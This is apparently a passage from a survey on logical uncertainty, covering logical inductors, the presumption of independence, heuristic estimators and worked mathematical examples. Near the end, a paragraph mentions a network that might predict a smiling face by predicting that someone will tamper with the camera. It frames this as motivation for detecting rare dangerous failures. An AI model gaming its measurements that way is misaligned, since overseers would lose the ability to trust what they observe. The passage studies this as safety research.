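The theory also covers cases where the agent's own choice is one of the linked computations. Suppose one option gives a sure reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that has been choosing the sure option, and treats the second reward as independent of its own choice, will expect 1 from switching but receive 0. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the sure 0.5 in nearly every round.

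Oesterheld and colleagues considered building an agent that maximizes expected reward using a logical inductor's probabilities. They concluded that this approach is problematic because the agent would have to estimate the rewards of options it doesn't take. Choosing at random some of the time can solve the problem, but they didn't want a theory of rationality to require randomness. They conjectured that combining logical inductors with random or pseudorandom choices could produce agents that meet their conditions.

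Oesterheld and colleagues also apply the theory to games in which each player's reward depends on what the other player's program does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They prove that some pairs of their agents learn to cooperate nearly all the time, though other pairs may not. Earlier work on such games included FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that FairBot only has to consider whether it finds the proof within its time limit. An agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available, and the survey presents this as a use for logical induction.

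## Independence as a default open to revision, 2022 to the present

A reasoner who has to give an estimate before anyone has found a proof must assume something about how the unknown quantities are related. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, propose treating them as independent by default, which they call the presumption of independence. A reasoner who has probabilities for two claims and knows nothing about how they are related multiplies the probabilities to estimate the chance that both are true, then revises the result if someone points out a relation. Christiano and colleagues consider this presumption almost unavoidable for anyone who has to name a number, because there is no reason to guess that the claims tend to agree or that they tend to differ.

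The mathematician Terence Tao had stated the same rule on his blog in 2012, along with a rule for revising the estimate. Once we know the common cause of two events, we treat them as independent given that cause. For programs A and B, which compute the same digit of pi, the cause is the digit. Both programs are certain to return "odd" if the digit is odd, and neither will if it is even, so averaging the two cases gives "both odd" a probability of 0.5.

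Christiano and colleagues illustrate the default with SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file into a 256-bit fingerprint. They ask whether any 256-bit input produces an output made entirely of zeros. Nobody can try all 2^256 inputs, but three assumptions of independence give an estimate:

1. If the inputs to each internal operation are independent, nearly every bit inside the function is equally likely to be 0 or 1, including the output bits.
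2. If the 256 output bits are independent, a given input produces all zeros with probability 2^−256.
3. If the outputs for different inputs are independent, the chance that no input works is (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256), or about 1/e.

The probability that such an input exists is therefore about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Trying one input and getting some other output lowers this by only about 2^−256. An argument that changed the probability by even 2^−128 would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

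But suppose somebody proved that no two of these inputs share an output. The 2^256 inputs would then produce all 2^256 possible outputs, so the probability that one of them produces all zeros would rise to 1. Each input would still have a 2^−256 chance of producing all zeros, so the proof would overturn only the third assumption.

### How far an estimate can move

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Christiano and colleagues estimate how likely a solution is without using the proof. For a given a and any b no larger than a, the sum aⁿ + bⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ. They count the sums and the perfect nth powers in that range and treat the two sets as unrelated. For example, when n = 4 and a = 6, there are six sums and one fourth power (7⁴) among 1,296 numbers, so the estimated chance of a match is 6/1,296, or about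 0.5%.

Combining the chances for every a gives 2.8% for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5, and 0.005% for all larger n together. The estimate for n = 4 then changes as they look for links:

| Consideration | Chance of a solution for n = 4 |
|---|---|
| Everything independent | 2.8% |
| 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105, which is not a fourth power, so a = 6 fails | 2.3% |
| Solutions with a common factor are only multiples of smaller ones | 1.4% |
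| Sums and fourth powers both crowd towards the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

None of these links matters much. Checking a modest number of small cases takes the reasoner to 99.99% confidence that there is no solution.

The method fails completely for cubes. The expected number of solutions grows without limit, though very slowly, so the estimated probability of a solution is 1. The reasoner expects about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but there are none. Under independence, that outcome has a probability of about 5%, which is not low enough to rule out the assumption.

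The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Further analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. The possible solutions are therefore linked, and if there are no small ones, there are none at all. This takes the probability of a solution from 1 to 0. As with consecutive primes, the original figure of 1 did not allow for an overlooked link.

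A similar calculation does well on an equation Euler studied. In 1769 he conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, but the independence estimate predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. In the smallest solution, d is 422,481.

Assuming independence can also give a good answer to one question and a poor answer to a closely related one. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls moving without friction on the left half of a pool table, and ask where they will be after 20 seconds. Describing all the balls takes 60 numbers, but four are enough if the balls are treated as independent. The estimated chance that most of them are on the left is then almost exactly 50%. But the method also predicts that the remaining bias to the left shrinks exponentially, when the true bias after t seconds shrinks only like 1/t^15. Most of the true bias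 comes from the rare case where all the balls start out moving almost straight up and down, so they never collide or cross the middle. The independence estimate misses this case because it treats each moment as a new chance for every pair of balls to collide.

For evidence that the default usually works, Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they produced and judged the arguments themselves, with no formal rule to separate good ones from spurious ones.

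### Heuristic estimators

A program can already read a statement and a supposed formal proof, then accept the statement, reject it, or stay neutral. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program, which they call a heuristic estimator, for arguments that fall short of proof. It reads a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess of the quantity's value. It takes a set because different arguments can support different estimates, whereas one proof settles a question.

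They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number, such as 3, is that number. |
| Linearity | The estimate of 2X + 5Y is twice the estimate of X plus five times the estimate of Y. |
| Respect for proofs | Any proof that X is at least 0 has a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the program reads. |
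| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X alone. |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing. |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates. |

The properties about irrelevance and independence remain informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" precisely enough. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

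Linearity and respect for proofs are enough to make the estimates of provably equal quantities match. Let A be 1 if the first pi program returns "odd" and 0 if it returns "even", define B the same way for the second program, and write E(X) for the estimate of X. Before any argument links the two programs, E(A) = E(B) = 0.5 and E(AB) = 0.25. Then someone supplies a proof that both programs compute the same digit.

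If A = B, and both are 0 or 1, then AB = A. The proof therefore shows that AB − A is at least 0 and that A − AB is at least 0. Respect for proofs gives

E(AB − A) ≥ 0 and E(A − AB) ≥ 0,

and linearity turns these into E(AB) ≥ E(A) and E(A) ≥ E(AB). The two estimates must be equal. The estimate for "A odd, B even" is E(A − AB), so it falls to 0.

These two properties do not determine whether E(AB) should rise to 0.5 or E(A) should fall to 0.25. A proof that the programs agree gives no information about whether the digit is odd, so it is irrelevant to A alone. The property on irrelevant arguments therefore keeps E(A) at 0.5, and E(AB) must rise to 0.5.

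One might prefer an estimator that makes no assumption about independence. Christiano and colleagues describe one that uses only proven limits and guesses the midpoint between them. Suppose A and B are so complicated that nobody can prove anything about either except that it is 0 or 1. The four products

AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B)

cover the four possible cases. Each lies between 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of 1/2, and the estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the cases must hold, so the products always add up to 1, and a bettor could make a Dutch book against this estimator. Multiplying gives 1/4 for each case, which adds up correctly.

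### How valid arguments can mislead

Unlike a correct proof, a valid heuristic argument can lead further from the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2. This is ordinary bad luck, and Christiano and colleagues don't think any estimator can avoid it.

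The problem becomes more serious when somebody chooses which arguments to present. Suppose there are 1,000 values, each +1 or −1 with no visible pattern, so the total is probably within about 60 of zero. A person who wants the total to look large can compute the values privately and present 300 of the +1s. Every argument is correct, but the estimate rises to 300. Christiano and colleagues show that for certain infinite sums, a selective presenter can push the estimate as high or as low as they like, however many terms the estimator has already been given.

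Letting someone argue the other side doesn't solve this. Suppose 300 of 900 values are +2 and the other 600 are −1, so the total is 0. Two debaters take turns, each revealing the value that most helps their side. After 300 turns each, the estimate is 600 − 300 = 300, because each argument for a high total moves the estimate by 2 and each argument for a low total moves it by only 1. With infinitely many suitably weighted terms, the estimate can grow without limit even though the true sum is finite.

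Christiano and colleagues conclude that an estimate is reasonable only if nobody has selected the arguments to mislead. Otherwise, the reasoner must also consider how the arguments were chosen. For example, if an advocate searched for the strongest argument and found only a weak one, that is evidence against the advocate's claim. Christiano and colleagues have so far seen the problem only in badly behaved quantities such as these sums. They write that it would call the whole project into question if it affected ordinary quantities too.

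Combining arguments is difficult even when everyone is sincere. Christiano and colleagues consider a network of points joined by weighted arrows, and estimate the total weight of all routes that visit every point once and return to the start. One argument corrects a simple estimate using the arrows that leave each point, and another corrects it using the arrows that arrive. Treating the corrections as independent means multiplying them, which works well on many networks. But when a few arrows have very large weights, the result is much less accurate than the uncorrected estimate.

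The two corrections share a cause. Each depends on the chance that arrows picked at random, in proportion to their weights, meet a certain condition. Picking the same arrow twice breaks both conditions. The estimate is usually much better if the conditions are treated as independent only when no arrow repeats, in line with Tao's rule for known links.

### Measuring the error in circuits

Christiano and colleagues suggest testing ideas on boolean circuits, which compute an output bit by combining input bits with operations such as AND and OR. The task is to estimate how often the output is 1 when each input is a fair coin flip. The simplest method works through the circuit, treating the inputs to each operation as independent.

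In their example, a circuit has three input bits, and its last operation returns 1 when two earlier bits differ. The method gives each of those bits a 3/8 chance of being 1, and so estimates that they differ with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. But both bits depend on a shared value, which makes them agree more often than independent bits would. They differ for only two of the eight possible inputs, so the true probability is 25%.

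A more careful method keeps track of how strongly pairs of quantities vary together and assumes independence only for pairs it hasn't examined. This can produce impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between X and Y is 0.9, and so is the correlation between Y and Z. If the method hasn't examined X and Z, it sets their correlation to 0. The expected value of (X − 2Y + Z)² then comes out as

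1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. The two known correlations already force X and Z to have a correlation of at least 0.62, so independence was never possible. A guess of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 gives 0.42 instead.

Christiano and colleagues developed a general version of this method that has all their properties except respect for proofs. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would throw away information and, in its simple form, break linearity. They can repair the method for pairs with a moderate increase in computing time, but they know of no repair for interactions among larger groups that avoids an exponential slowdown.

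Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), includes a chapter on circuit estimation, in which he concentrates on linearity and respect for proofs and asks what else an estimator needs. His introduction describes the same difficulty with medical tests. If 0.1% of people have a disease, and a positive test is ten times as likely for those who have it, one positive result raises a person's probability of having it to about 1%. A second positive result from an independent test of the same quality raises it to about 9%. If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the probability should stay at about 1%. A patient often doesn't know how the tests' errors are related.

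When the links are fully known, it is possible to calculate how wrong independence is. Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, does this for engineers who compare two circuits using a few summary measurements. A circuit with four input bits has 16 possible inputs, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 functions it might compute. Score each output as +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1. One measurement adds all 16 scores, and another subtracts the total for the second half of the list from the total for the first half. Thornton counts the functions that match both measurements, and assuming independence gives a different count:

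| Sum | Difference | Matching functions | Count if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3,136 | 1,573 | 1.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 4,900 | 2,527 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 4 | 448 | 222 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1,398 | 0 |

Eight scores of +1 or −1 always have an even total, and so do four. A sum of 4 and a difference of 2 would require the first four scores to total 3, so no function matches the last row. Assuming independence assigns probability to impossible combinations like this one, so the possible ones get only about half the probability they should. The coin-flip table for programs A and B has the same pattern.

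Thornton shows that as the circuits grow, the ratio for any set of these measurements approaches a power of 2 that a computer can find quickly. The paper's summary describes the error as equal to that number, but the proof gives it only as a limit, and the ratios in the table fall on both sides of 2. If the measurements cover separate parts of the list, the ratio is exactly 1 and multiplying is correct. If there are ten measurements, with the first taking the overall sum and each of the rest splitting a part whose total the others already fix, the ratio approaches 2^9 = 512. Multiplying was wrong by the same factor for ten programs that share a digit.

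The error makes engineers overconfident. If every function is equally likely beforehand, the probability that two circuits with matching measurements compute the same function is 1 divided by the number of matching functions, so halving the count doubles the apparent probability. Thornton's limit applies only to measurements of this additive kind, so it can't be used to find the size of the error for heuristic estimators in general.

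### Errors an estimator should not predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. If it predicts that its estimate will rise when it is given the next argument, it should raise the estimate now.

Their example adds up the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, each digit is estimated at the average, 4.5, so the estimated total is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate is the true total, 78. Nothing at the start indicated whether the estimate would rise or fall.

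They state the requirement in two forms. Under "iterated estimation", the estimator's present estimate must equal its guess of what it would estimate after reading more arguments. Under "error orthogonality", its estimate of one quantity must not help predict its error on another, provided it had the relevant arguments when it made both estimates. If it did help, the estimator could improve the second estimate by adding some multiple of the first.

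A programmer could make an estimator satisfy iterated estimation by having it return its current estimate whenever it is given a question about its own future estimates. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues don't want an estimator to satisfy the property this way, and they leave open whether such a special case would be compatible with linearity and respect for proofs.

These requirements also don't expose a link that the estimator has missed. Suppose the estimator still gives B an estimate of 0.5 after A has finished. Before it receives A's output, its expected value for (B − 0.5) × A is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, because it treats A and B as independent, so the check finds no error. Dawid's coherent forecaster was similarly certain of being well calibrated, because the check used the forecaster's own probabilities.

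Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also tried an objective version, which averages the errors over a stated collection of problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if its error multiplied by X averages 0. This test would detect the mistake about A and B. If half the digits are odd across many pairs of programs, (B − 0.5) × A is 0.5 when the digit is odd and 0 when it is even, so it averages 0.25 instead of 0.

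The objective version also has serious problems. They proved that for one task, estimating the expected product of normally distributed variables that may be correlated, it is #P-hard to compute an accurate estimator of a simple linear form. This computation is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists. Approximate accuracy is easier to achieve, at least under certain assumptions about the predictors.

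Their other test used the permanent of a grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, and larger grids follow a similar rule. Fitting a linear formula to three predictors produced an accurate estimator, but it sometimes gave negative answers for grids of positive numbers, whose permanents must be positive. A more natural estimator based on the same predictors avoided negative answers but wasn't accurate. They concluded that the objective approach was unlikely to succeed, and left open how to state the principle properly.

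### Whether every coincidence has a reason

Assuming independence until an argument overturns it is most useful if such an argument exists whenever the assumption is wrong. In 2023 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a no-coincidence principle, which holds that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. By this principle, if two programs agreed on a million digits, somebody could in theory explain why. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues name the principle as an important motivation for their work.

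Christiano and colleagues had already made a related conjecture, that every true statement has some heuristic argument that makes it at least plausible. They treat it partly as a prediction about mathematical practice. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that, when divided by 4, primes leave remainder 3 slightly more often than remainder 1. A heuristic explanation came much later. If we count primes together with their powers, the two remainders should be about equally common. But the square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves must leave remainder 3 more often.

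Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians have explained most well-studied patterns like this one, even where they have no proof, and expect that a thorough investigation of an unexplained pattern would usually explain it within months or years.

An estimator can satisfy Christiano and colleagues' conjecture in an uninteresting way, by never giving a statement probability 0 without a disproof. It could also reserve some probability for links that nobody has noticed. They want to know whether such caution is justified, because the missing argument may not exist.

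*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) considers the possibility that the principle works often enough to guide mathematicians but is false in general. Mathematicians who trust it may dismiss any claim that, if true, would be an unexplained coincidence. They would then rarely discover true claims of that kind, and the principle would look better supported than it is.

Christiano and colleagues argue against this kind of selection effect, saying that many researchers would find an inexplicable pattern extremely interesting and would remember it. That is a fair reply for patterns people have already noticed, but not for areas where nobody looks, and they also say that mathematicians avoid subjects without the structure that makes proofs possible. The record of explained patterns therefore supports the principle only for the parts of mathematics that people have chosen to study.

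### Learning a link and being shown one

An agent that sees two programs agree often enough can become confident that they always will, without knowing why. A heuristic estimator given an argument that the two series have the same sum would instead revise its estimates for every digit at once, without seeing any outputs.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish inductive from deductive reasoning. Suppose someone wants the sum of 2^256 terms and has computed 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and each equals 7. By inductive reasoning, the other terms are probably 7 too, so the estimate of the whole sum changes enormously. A purely deductive estimator corrects only the 1,000 terms it has seen until somebody gives a reason why the others should be 7.

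Logical inductors reason inductively, using bets on logical statements to learn how the statements are linked. Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor wouldn't automatically raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the argument that treats primes as independent. It would start to give such arguments weight only after they had predicted well.

A reasoner can learn from a program's outputs even when its code is unreadable. If somebody scrambles the code without changing what it computes, running it on random inputs works as well as before, but a reasoner looking for an argument has to unscramble it first. Arguments work better for very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 by random sampling would take about 2^256 trials, but an argument about the program's structure can sometimes do it far faster.

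Christiano and colleagues are interested in neural networks partly because developers judge them mainly by running them on many examples, which can miss rare failures. If a network fails dangerously on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. An argument based on the network's internal structure might give a better estimate of the failure rate. It might also show whether a network that predicts a smiling face on camera does so by predicting a smiling person in the room or by predicting that someone will tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues hope for both uses, but neither is straightforward.

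They don't suggest relying on arguments alone. They would stop betting on the independence estimate if checks found no more twin primes beyond some point, long before anyone had explained the change.
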